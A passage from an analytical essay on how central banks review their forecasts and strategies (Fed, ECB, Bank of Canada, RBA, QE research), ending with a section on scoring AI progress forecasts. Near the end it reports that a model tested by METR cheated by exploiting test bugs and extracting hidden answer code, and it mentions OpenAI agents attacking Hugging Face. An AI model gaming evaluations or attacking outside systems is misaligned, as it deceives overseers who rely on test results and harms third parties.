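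The policymakers also relied heavily on one mistake they had made in 2015, when they thought the economy was closer to maximum employment than it was. But such estimates have been wrong in the other direction too. According to Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces*, a commentary by economists, estimates of the economy's spare capacity between 2002 and 2014 were consistently too high, by 1.5 percentage points on average. A strategy that corrects for underestimating maximum employment will do worse when the committee overestimates it.

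Policymakers acknowledged in the statement that their goals could conflict, but they seem not to have worked through the implications. Romer and Romer could not tell whether the FOMC had meant to let inflation rise until employment recovered or had not imagined that inflation would pass its target first. Filling in the four cases in the table above would have raised the question without requiring a forecast of the pandemic.

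In Fed staff simulations for the 2025 review, responding only to shortfalls in employment produced slightly more inflation than responding to deviations in either direction. It made little difference to average employment and lowered the chance of interest rates reaching their lower bound. When the staff allowed for supply limits that make inflation rise faster as the economy approaches them, the same strategy could produce rapid increases in inflation. They therefore advised a committee following it to respond forcefully to the first signs of inflation, whereas under the September 2020 guidance the FOMC was to wait.

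### The 2025 review

The Fed announced its second review in November 2024 and used the same three inputs. It held ten Fed Listens events between March and June and a research conference in May, where academics presented six papers. Staff wrote ten papers, and the FOMC discussed the review at five consecutive meetings:

| Meeting in 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|
| January | The 2019–2020 review and reviews by foreign central banks |
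| March | The labour market and maximum employment |
| May | Forecast errors, the causes of inflation and the choice of inflation strategy |
| June | Risk, uncertainty and communication |
| July | The wording of the new statement |

The committee approved the new statement unanimously, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025).

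*The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review* (Reeve, 2025) reports that people at the Fed Listens events said the high cost of essentials was a burden even though jobs were plentiful, and that many of their most pressing economic worries were outside the Fed's control. Such meetings can show policymakers which of their mistakes hurt people most, but they do little to prepare the Fed for different economic conditions because people naturally talk about current ones.

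Reeve sets the old and new wording side by side. The main changes were:

| Subject | 2020 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | Interest rates will often be near the lower bound | The strategy should work in a broad range of conditions |
| Past low inflation | Aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time | Removed |
| High employment | Respond only to shortfalls | "Shortfalls" removed, but employment above its estimated maximum need not threaten price stability |
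| Maximum employment | A broad-based and inclusive goal | The highest level that can last while prices are stable |
| Conflict between goals | Consider shortfalls of employment and deviations of inflation | Take a balanced approach, considering how far each goal is from being met |
| Inflation expectations | Keep them anchored at 2% | Act forcefully to keep them anchored at 2% |

The FOMC kept the 2% target, the yearly vote in January, the promise of another review in about five years, and the statement that it would use all its tools if rates reached the lower bound. It removed both the shortfalls language and the description of maximum employment as broad-based and inclusive, so it did not have to decide which had done more harm.

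Brookings thinks the Fed listened to its critics, and the new wording does follow much of their advice. English and Sack had argued against both average inflation targeting and the shortfalls language. Kohn had wanted the committee to define maximum employment as a level consistent with stable prices. Romer and Romer, however, had suggested keeping some allowance for past low inflation, but only when interest rates are at the lower bound.

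Employ America thinks removing the whole strategy was an overreaction. It is satisfied with most of the new employment language, because the committee still recognises that its estimates of maximum employment are uncertain. It mainly objects that the statement gives no new guidance on supply shocks, such as tariffs, which raise prices and reduce output. Raising interest rates in response limits inflation but increases job losses. The group accuses the Fed of "fighting the last war", a criticism that applies at least as well to the 2020 statement.

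Money and Banking is harsher about the old strategy. It argues that average inflation targeting failed because the FOMC never specified its terms, which left the committee more discretion. It recommends such strategies only in exceptional cases, if at all. The vagueness was a fault, but it does not explain the delay, because by the autumn of 2021 inflation was high enough to satisfy almost any reasonable version of the formula.

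### What the second review left out

The review also left gaps. The FOMC had excluded the 2% inflation target from the review from the start. Few people wanted to raise the target while inflation was above it, but Kohn thought the committee should at least explain why 2% was the right number. The staff papers covered forecasts, the labour market, inflation and possible strategies, but none focused on why the FOMC had waited until March 2022 to raise interest rates, a question the Fed left largely to outsiders.

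The 2025 review also did little to evaluate forward guidance and bond purchases. Leduc and colleagues explain that the committee had not recently needed to expand its tools. Brookings notes that the Fed did not publicly draw lessons from how it had used these tools during the pandemic.

This is the most important gap, because the staff's case for dropping average inflation targeting rested partly on forward guidance. In their models, average inflation targeting worked better than ordinary inflation targeting when interest rates were often near the lower bound, but the difference nearly disappeared if the bank with an ordinary target also used well-designed forward guidance. The FOMC will therefore probably need forward guidance the next time rates fall to zero, even though it contributed more than any other tool to the delay in 2021. A review could have covered, for instance, whether such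 guidance should expire once inflation passes 3%.

It is too early to judge the new strategy by its results. The Federal Reserve says the revisions are in many ways consistent with how it was already setting policy, so they may have changed few decisions. In October 2026, 14 months after the new statement, the FOMC held its rate at 3.75–4%. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) acknowledged that inflation had been above the target for nearly six years, mostly under the previous statement. He also said energy prices were rising again, so the committee now faces the kind of shock on which Employ America had wanted clearer guidance.

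### Changes under Warsh in 2026

The FOMC put off decisions about its communications when it released the 2025 statement, and Warsh later began making them himself. At his first meeting as chair, in June 2026, the committee cut its statement from 341 words in April to 132 and dropped all forward guidance, as AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026) reported. Warsh thinks markets have come to depend too much on guidance, which he considers more useful in crises and downturns. An analyst told AP that less guidance could make markets more volatile and raise mortgage rates by perhaps a quarter of a point.

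Less guidance makes it easier for the FOMC to change course, which it failed to do in 2021. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the committee acted late. Romer and Romer could trace the 2021 delay because the committee had published its conditions for raising rates and then measured the economy against them in its minutes.

One of Warsh's five task forces is reviewing communications, including press conferences and the quarterly projections. These projections include the "dot plot", an anonymous chart of where each policymaker expects interest rates to be. Money and Banking argues that the Fed should name the policymakers and publish the economic forecasts behind each dot, so that outsiders can see how each policymaker would respond to inflation. It warns that abolishing the chart without replacing it would make the Fed less accountable.

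Another task force is re-examining how the Fed understands and responds to inflation, so the Fed has partly reopened its framework only a year after finishing the last review. Warsh is keeping the 2% target for now, and the FOMC would still have to decide on any change to the strategy. Warsh also opened a conference held by the task force on productivity and jobs in November 2026 (Warsh, 2026, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh at the Federal Reserve’s Productivity and Jobs*).

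The strategy meetings planned for 2027 and 2028 could make the five-year timetable less important. Warsh wants them to give the committee time for "thinking anew about big questions", according to NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability*. More frequent discussions would let the FOMC correct a bad strategy sooner. But they could also lead it to change course after every shock, leaving the public unsure what the strategy is.

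### The euro area and Canada

The European Central Bank also revised its strategy after years of low inflation. In July 2021 it replaced its aim of inflation "below, but close to, 2%" with a 2% target, and said it would consider inflation above and below the target equally undesirable. It did not promise to make up for past low inflation. In June 2025 it completed an assessment of this strategy, narrower than a full review. It kept the target and said it would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting deviations in either direction. It plans the next assessment for 2030.

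The Bank of Canada's timetable is more binding because its inflation target is set in an agreement that it and the federal government normally renew every five years. The current agreement expires at the end of 2026. Before the last renewal, in 2021, the Bank used model simulations and public consultations to compare its strategy with several alternatives, including average inflation targeting. It kept a 2% target in the middle of a range from 1% to 3%. For the 2026 renewal, its governor, Tiff Macklem, said in 2025 that the Bank would not question the 2% target and would study supply shocks, housing costs and measures of underlying inflation. Neither the Canadian government nor the Bank can change the agreed target alone, whereas the FOMC can rewrite its strategy statement whenever it chooses.

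## How far reviews are independent, and whether they change anything

The Bank of Canada does its own research for each renewal of its target, but the Australian government commissioned outsiders to review its central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA). The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced the review in July 2022. In the other cases, the institution under review or its governing board set the terms.

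### Who controls each review

| | Bernanke review | IMF evaluation office | Federal Reserve, 2019–20 and 2025 | Australian review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The Bank's Court | The office's director, who chooses the topics | The FOMC | The Treasurer |
| Who wrote it | Bernanke, with the Bank's evaluation office | The office's staff and consultants | The FOMC, using staff and academic papers | Three outside experts |
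| What it left out | Past policy decisions | Loan programmes still in progress | The 2% inflation target | A verdict on the latest six months |
| What the reviewers could see | Whatever Bernanke asked for, which did not include old transcripts | Nearly all IMF documents, where written records existed | The Fed's own records | The RBA's answers to the panel's requests, among other evidence |
| Who could edit or reply | The Bank, which replied on the day of publication | Staff, who comment on drafts, and the managing director, who replies in writing | The FOMC, which wrote the final statement | The Government, which replied when it released the report |
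| Who checks implementation | The Bank | The IMF's Office of Internal Audit | The FOMC | The RBA |

The four institutions differ a lot in how independent their reviewers are, but much less in how independently they check whether the advice was followed. All four check their own progress, although the IMF at least gives the job to its auditors. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on people who would like the advice to have been followed.

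The Australian panel was unusually open about its evidence. RBA Review's *Review papers* lists at least four written requests for information that the panel sent to the RBA, and the answers it published. Outsiders can check what the RBA told the panel, whereas Bernanke's 60 or so interviews were private. Private interviews may still bring out more criticism, because staff are unlikely to put complaints in an official answer.

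### The Australian review

According to the Australian Treasury's *Reserve Bank of Australia review*, the panel of Carolyn Wilkins, Renée Fry-McKibbin and Gordon de Brouwer carried out the first wide-ranging review of the RBA since the 1990s. They could examine its policy framework, governance, leadership and culture, a much wider remit than Bernanke's. In *An RBA fit for the future* (RBA Review, 2023), they looked back over three decades and called the framework "broadly fit for purpose", but said they were not judging the past six months.

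They made 51 recommendations, of which 24 were for the RBA, 17 for the Government and 10 for both. These were some of the results by December 2025, according to a progress report by the Reserve Bank of Australia:

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Give monetary policy two goals, price stability and full employment | In law since March 2025 |
| Create an expert board to set interest rates | In law since March 2025, with six external members out of nine |
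| Create a separate board, with an external chair, to oversee the RBA's management | Created, but the governor chairs it for at least five years |
| Remove the Treasurer's power to overrule the RBA | Not adopted |
| Remove the RBA's power to direct private banks' lending | Not adopted |
| Hold fewer and longer meetings, and publish the votes | Done, without members' names |
| Explain how the RBA would use tools other than its interest rate | Expected in 2026 |
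| Review the policy framework regularly | Planned every five years from 2030, jointly with the Treasury |

This review led to reforms that no central bank could have made alone, because a government can change the law. But the conflict of interest remained. The Treasurer commissioned the review and could still overrule the RBA after it. Parliament passed the law, so keeping that power may not have been the Treasurer's choice. The next framework review may be less independent, because the RBA and the Treasury will conduct it themselves, and the head of the Treasury sits on the board that sets interest rates.

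The RBA says it and the Government have addressed 41 of the 51 recommendations, or 80%. The count includes the two that the Government did not adopt and the one on the management board that it modified. Without these three, the total is 38, or 75%. Another of the 41 was that the RBA make itself publicly accountable for delivering change. The RBA counts this recommendation as addressed because it published the progress report, and it has also promised to take part in outside capability reviews from 2032.

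### How kindly central banks judge their own policies

The most direct evidence on self-assessment comes from research on central banks' bond purchases, known as quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) covers 54 studies of how QE and similar programmes affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. It compares studies by central bank employees with those by other economists, whom it calls academics.

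The table shows the largest effect that each study found at any point after the purchases, scaled to purchases worth 1% of GDP:

| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on output | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Median effect on output | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Average effect on prices | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Median effect on prices | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Share of studies with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
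| Share of studies with a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

They also estimated this regression:

effect = country term + *β* × share of authors from central banks + controls + *u*

The controls are the number of authors and their average experience. *β* is the expected difference between a study written entirely by central bankers and one written entirely by academics. The estimate was 0.15 percentage points for output, just short of significance at the 5% level, and 0.20 for prices, which was clearly significant. The gap remained when Fabo and colleagues controlled for the type of economic model and when they looked only at published papers. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their summaries according to a word list the researchers made for the purpose, but there was no significant difference on two standard word lists.

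The career findings are more worrying but are based on less data. Fabo and colleagues converted job titles into six ranks and followed central bank authors to their next recorded job change. Of 33 cases, 19 were promotions, 10 involved no change of rank and 4 were demotions. Authors whose estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger did better by about 0.6 of a rank, roughly half the step from economist to senior economist. Estimated effects on inflation had no significant relation to careers. The output result was no longer significant when they included authors with no recorded job change within five years. They suspect that many of those authors had out-of-date CVs online, but some must have stayed in the same job.

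Managers have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, nine said managers always reviewed papers before release, and 16 said the head of research always had to approve them. At eight, the board was at least sometimes involved in approval. Much of this may be ordinary quality control. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders publicly opposed the European Central Bank's asset purchases, found smaller effects on output than academics did. This is consistent with pressure from the bank's leaders, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated effects on output.

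If central bankers were mainly protecting their employer, they should judge their own bank's purchases most favourably. Fabo and colleagues found no evidence of this, but the test was weak because few studies covered more than one country. The gap could also arise without any pressure if economists who believe in policy intervention are more likely to join central banks.

#### The dispute over extreme estimates

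Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, challenged the comparison of effect sizes. They are hardly neutral, since one of the 54 studies is their own, published while both worked at the Bank of England and Weale sat on its Monetary Policy Committee. But they are right that an ordinary regression squares each error, so a few extreme studies can create most of a gap in effect sizes.

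Suppose that five academic studies and four central bank studies all find an effect of 0.1%, and a fifth central bank study finds 1.1%. The median is 0.1% in both groups, but the central bank average is 0.3%, which suggests that central bankers find effects three times as large as academics do.

Weale and Wieladek therefore repeated the regressions with two methods that give extreme studies less weight. Their estimates of *β*, with the same controls, were:

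| Method | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Median regression | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MS regression, which is more resistant to extreme studies | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Across all the versions they ran, only one of 24 estimates from the two methods was significant at the 5% level. They say the findings on tone and careers do hold up, but their briefing gives no figures for either.

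In a second paper also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied that nobody should ignore the extreme studies. The five studies that found the largest peak effects on output, including Weale and Wieladek's, had all appeared in respectable journals and averaged well over 200 citations. Each of the ten studies with the largest peak effects had at least one central bank author. When Fabo and colleagues compared central bankers' estimates with the others at 152 points of the distribution, the central bankers' were higher at 151, but most of the differences were not significant.

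The two teams partly answer different questions. Central bankers wrote nearly all the studies with very large effects. Officials have cited some of those studies in speeches, which doesn't show that the estimates are right but does mean that the average gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates matters for public debate. There is only weak evidence, however, that a typical central bank economist reports larger effects than a typical academic.

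A much larger collection of studies gives another reason not to rely on journal prestige. In *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues examined 409 studies of interest rate changes. Studies in top journals reported larger effects, but those journals also had a stronger tendency to publish only striking results. Correcting for this tendency across the whole collection reduced the average peak fall in prices after a one-percentage-point rate rise from 0.75% to about 0.15%. If academics exaggerate too, they are not a neutral standard for judging central bankers. Central bank authors reported much the same effects as everyone else, even though central banks had a reputation at stake here as well, so the gap in the QE studies may not be typical.

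*Optimal Inflation Rate* (Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 777 estimates of the best long-run inflation rate from 116 studies. Central bank authors recommended inflation 0.74 percentage points lower than university authors did, after allowing for differences between their models. This suggests they weren't defending their employers' 2% targets, since the average across studies was only 0.6% and a defence of 2% would more likely have led them to recommend higher rates. The average doesn't prove 2% wrong, partly because official price indices measure inflation imperfectly, but it shows that the right target is still an open question, which the FOMC twice left out of its reviews.

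All of this evidence is about research papers, which may differ from reviews. Fabo and colleagues note that outside reviewers of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that its research tended to support the "house view". A small example is the overconfident claim about rival forecasts in the summary of the Bank of England's forecast evaluation. Readers could correct it because the Bank had published the figures.

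### Whether reviews improve decisions

Comparing forecast errors before and after a review is a poor test of whether the review improved the forecasts, because the difference mostly reflects the size of the shocks. The Bank of England's typical one-year inflation error grew about sixfold after the reviews of 2012 and 2015, but this doesn't show that the reviews made the forecasts worse.

Comparing forecast errors before and after a review can overstate the review's effect. The RMSE of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts fell from 4.8 percentage points for those made between November 2021 and August 2022 to 0.9 for those made between November 2022 and November 2023. A review published in the autumn of 2022 would have seemed to cut the typical error by four fifths, but Bernanke did not report until April 2024, after the Bank had made all of these forecasts. Institutions usually commission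 reviews after unusually large errors, so errors will tend to shrink afterwards whatever the reviewer says.

A fairer test would compare the reviewed bank with forecasters who faced the same shocks:

change in relative accuracy = (bank's RMSE after / others' RMSE after) ÷ (bank's RMSE before / others' RMSE before)

Suppose the Bank's RMSE falls from 4.6 to 0.9 after a review, while private forecasters' RMSE falls from 4.7 to 1.0. The Bank's RMSE has dropped by 80%, but the formula gives 0.92, so the review can be credited with an improvement of only about 8%.

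Private forecasters are a useful comparison because their one-year inflation errors have a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so most of the shocks cancel out when one set of errors is subtracted from the other. If both sets have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the gap between them is √(2 × (1 − 0.97)), or about a quarter, of that size. But private forecasters read the Bank's forecasts, so their own may improve when the Bank's do, which would hide part of a review's benefit.

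None of the reviews described so far ran this test on an earlier review. Bernanke's figures allow a rough version that compares the Bank of England with other central banks. When inflation surged, the Bank's errors grew about as much as those of several others, so there is no sign that its earlier reviews had made it better at handling a large shock. But the comparison is limited because the other banks were also examining their own work. It would also miss any lasting improvement from the Bank's reviews that reduced its errors both before and during the surge.

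The IMF could run a much better test because it forecasts for about 190 countries. It could give new guidance to a random half of its teams of country economists for the first few years, then compare their forecast errors with those of the other half. Random selection would remove the problem that reviews tend to follow large errors.

Testing whether reviews improve decisions is harder, because a bank can forecast well and still set the wrong interest rate. Researchers would need many cases in which reviewed and unreviewed committees faced similar conditions with similar information. They could then compare how quickly each responded and what happened to inflation and employment. Central banks face so few severe crises that such a study might take decades.

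Institutions therefore tend to report how many recommendations they have completed. These counts can reveal neglect, as the IMF's overdue actions do, but they measure activity rather than results. The RBA reports one early sign of a change in behaviour. In its latest staff survey, more employees agreed that colleagues openly discuss differing opinions before decisions are made. This is closer to a result than a new procedure is. However, the RBA doesn't give the figures, and more open discussion does not guarantee better decisions.

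Some of the best evidence that reviews correct too little is that they keep finding the same errors, such as the Bank of England's overprediction of unemployment and the IMF's optimism in forecasts for large loans. An earlier review may still have helped, since the error might otherwise have been larger. The Bank's average error in forecasting unemployment two years ahead shrank between 2015–19 and 2022–25. But forecasters can easily correct a known bias like this, so the fact that it lasted a decade is evidence that the follow-up was weak.

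### Two possible harms

A review held after a crisis can prepare an institution for the wrong problem, as the FOMC's 2020 strategy for low inflation did. Learning from the last crisis is still sensible if something like it is likely to happen again. Suppose that a reform would reduce the damage by two units in a repeat of the last crisis and add three units in the opposite kind. If *p* is the chance that the next crisis resembles the last, the reform is worth making only if

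2*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 60%. Reviewers can rarely estimate such a chance precisely, but they can at least test a proposed strategy against the opposite crisis before recommending it.

The Bank of England has been luckier, because the work it did on energy and scenarios after the 2021–22 shock suited the next shock, another jump in energy prices in 2026. That work would have helped much less if the next crisis had begun with a collapse in demand.

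The other danger is that a published review protects an institution's reputation without changing much. The Bank of England's Court took 20 months to approve the business case for Bernanke's recommendations. New data systems take time to plan, so the delay does not show bad faith, but the Bank got credit for accepting the advice long before anyone could judge whether the Bank would follow it.

Central banks also have a respectable reason to protect their reputations. Fabo and colleagues point out that favourable research may make a policy more effective, presumably because people act on the belief that it will work. A bank could therefore play down criticism in the sincere belief that this serves the public. That makes the problem harder to fix, because honest staff may see little wrong with playing down criticism.

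A review can also replace the inquiry people wanted, as Bernanke's did for the British MPs whose main question was outside his remit. Parliament could avoid this by writing the remit itself, although the Australian panel, which worked for the Government, also declined to judge the RBA's most recent decisions.

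## Keeping and scoring forecasts about AI

Central banks compare their forecasts with published figures and look for the causes of the errors. People who forecast AI progress can do the same if they keep dated forecasts, state their assumptions and agree beforehand how to measure the result. Several groups already grade AI forecasts, but they often face disputes about what actually happened.

### What forecasters need to record

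| | Inflation forecast | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Inflation in a given quarter | A test score on a given date |
| Outturn | The official inflation rate | The score from a named tester, on a named version of the test |
| Conditioning assumptions | Energy prices, interest rates, fiscal policy | Computing power, test set-up, pauses in training |
| Simple rival | A model that uses only past inflation | Extrapolation of the past trend |

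One of the best-known measures of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

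probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length for 80% reliability is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. A forecast of task length can therefore be scored only if it includes the reliability level.

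### How AI 2027 did

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. These were some of the results:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outturn |
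|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which OpenAI was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by about a fifth as much as predicted.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The group first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, which gave 58–66%. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The group prefers the lower figures because it thinks computing power should count for less than that share. This is sensible, but graders can avoid appearing to choose a result by publishing the weights with the forecast.

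The group also found an error in a graph it had published. The 80% task length had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. An archive needs to keep both the model run and the published graph, because comparing outcomes with the run is a better test of the model, while comparing them with the graph is a better test of what readers were told.

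A problem with data vintages distorted another grade. The scenario predicted how much AI would speed up software research, and the group later lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the very low grade came mostly from this revision, because the group had compared its new estimate with its unrevised forecast. Suppose forecasters expect the speed-up to rise from 1.3 to 1.5, but later decide that it started at 1.1 and has reached 1.3. It has risen by as much as they predicted, but comparing the new figure with the old starting point shows no progress.

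The group graded its own predictions, but it published each quantitative prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check those grades. Others have graded public figures' predictions, with mixed success because many are vague. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" as mostly false, but notes that the claim is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. Aidan McLau's prediction is much easier to score. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem in 2025, and none did.

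### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on general forecasting questions. The panel is due to run for three years. The institute corrected its report after outside critics found an error in how it had presented a question about what the panel would later conclude, according to a discussion of the institute's launch post.

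The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts badly underestimated some kinds of AI progress. In a tournament it held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that AI systems achieved in July 2025. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 1.91 and 1.67. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

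Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. In a separate survey, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also expected the combined revenue of the leading AI companies to be about half of what it was. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the overly high benchmark forecasts for 2025 gave forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. On this evidence, graders should estimate bias separately for each kind of question.

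The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 can be compared with a simple trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. There were 255 days left in the year, so a trend extrapolation gives

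forecast = 1.5 × 2^(255 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Basis | Task length at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to the original long-run trend | 3.5 hours |
| 188 days | Revised trend since 2019 | 3.8 hours |
| 129 days | Revised trend since 2023 | 5.9 hours |
| 4 months | A common recent estimate | 6.4 hours |

The first rate is close to the seven-month doubling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. That paper fits its trend to 50% reliability, and the revised rates, which come from Poleg in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, are also for 50%, but the panel was asked about 80%. METR considers the two trends very similar, so using the 50% rates is reasonable, though a careful grader would fit the rival forecast to the 80% data.

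The median expert's forecast implies a doubling every 216 days. In effect, the experts expected the slower long-run trend to continue and gave little weight to the faster recent one.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% task length of 3 hours 6 minutes. The four-month trend would have reached that level in late August, and the 207-day trend in late November. Some of this jump probably came from a starting point that was too low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam dates the model to early 2026, so the true frontier was probably already above 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

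Naam's edited copy of METR's chart, published in November, shows the same model at 4 hours. That would already exceed all three medians, while 3 hours 6 minutes exceeds only the public's. METR has also changed its tests since the survey. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Whoever scores the panel in January will need to decide which set of tasks to use.

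Because task length grows by doubling, it makes sense to measure the error in doublings:

forecast error = log₂(outturn / forecast)

If the actual figure is 6.4 hours, the median expert's forecast was 0.9 doublings too low. If it is 3.1 hours, the forecast was 0.1 doublings too high.

### Disputed outturns

The choice between two sets of tasks is a small problem compared with cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR reported three estimates of its 50% task length:

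| Treatment of cheating | Task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for measuring how much the model can do without cheating, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Forecasters can therefore lack a usable outturn even if they specify in advance how cheating will be scored.

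Revisions to method matter less but affect more models. In March, METR (2026) explained that an unneeded penalty term had made its fitted curves too shallow. Correcting this cut recent models' 50% task lengths by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and generally raised the 80% figures. Statistics offices usually revise old figures because they have received more data, whereas METR had found a mistake in its model. Other reasonable choices would change the figures further. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for example, reduces the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12.0 hours to 7.2.

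The same model's results show that the measure can behave strangely near its limits. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% task length as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the figure fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. The model's failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the estimate for long ones. METR also had little evidence about long tasks. It had increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed humans on only five of them (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

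METR at least publishes its code, its data and a dated list of changes, so a grader can recover the version of the data that a forecast was based on. However, its list of models has gaps because it does not test every important release. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR 2026) used five other tasks.

Naam's more basic objection is that the tests are too tidy. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting a general index of AI capability into METR's measure gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is expected, since company researchers know their own systems and would finish many of METR's tasks much faster than the people METR timed. METR's November results are consistent with Naam's, because models were still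 weaker at judgement than at coding.

Company data on AI agents' success rates are also an imperfect outturn, because researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 50%. If agents improve to 90% and 30%, and researchers respond by making three quarters of the tasks hard, the overall rate falls to 45%. A grader would need results for a fixed mix of tasks to see the improvement.

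### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's best-known forecast about itself had no agreed outturn to be scored against. In October 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman said the company was on track to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

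This definition does not specify a success rate or limit human help. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November it put the success rate at 35% for such tasks, up from 13% in March, and at 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23%, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Readers could therefore accept that OpenAI met its goal if they expect an intern to fail often and ask for help, but not if they expect reliable work.

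OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could still make that goal testable by publishing a fixed set of task types, a required success rate and a limit on interventions, and by asking an outsider to grade the results.

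### Separating causes

Once the outcome is clear, forecasters can separate wrong assumptions from other errors, as the Bank of England does with energy prices. They would rerun the forecast with the actual growth in computing power, test set-up and length of any pauses. Forecasters can rerun a formal model this way but not a panel's opinions, so a panel can instead give conditional forecasts from the start. In a pilot survey for METR (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical results occurred.

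Rough arithmetic can rule out some explanations for a missed forecast. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If task length doubles every four months, even stopping all progress for two weeks lowers a year-end forecast by only about 8%, from 6.4 hours to 5.9, so the pause alone could not explain a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two.

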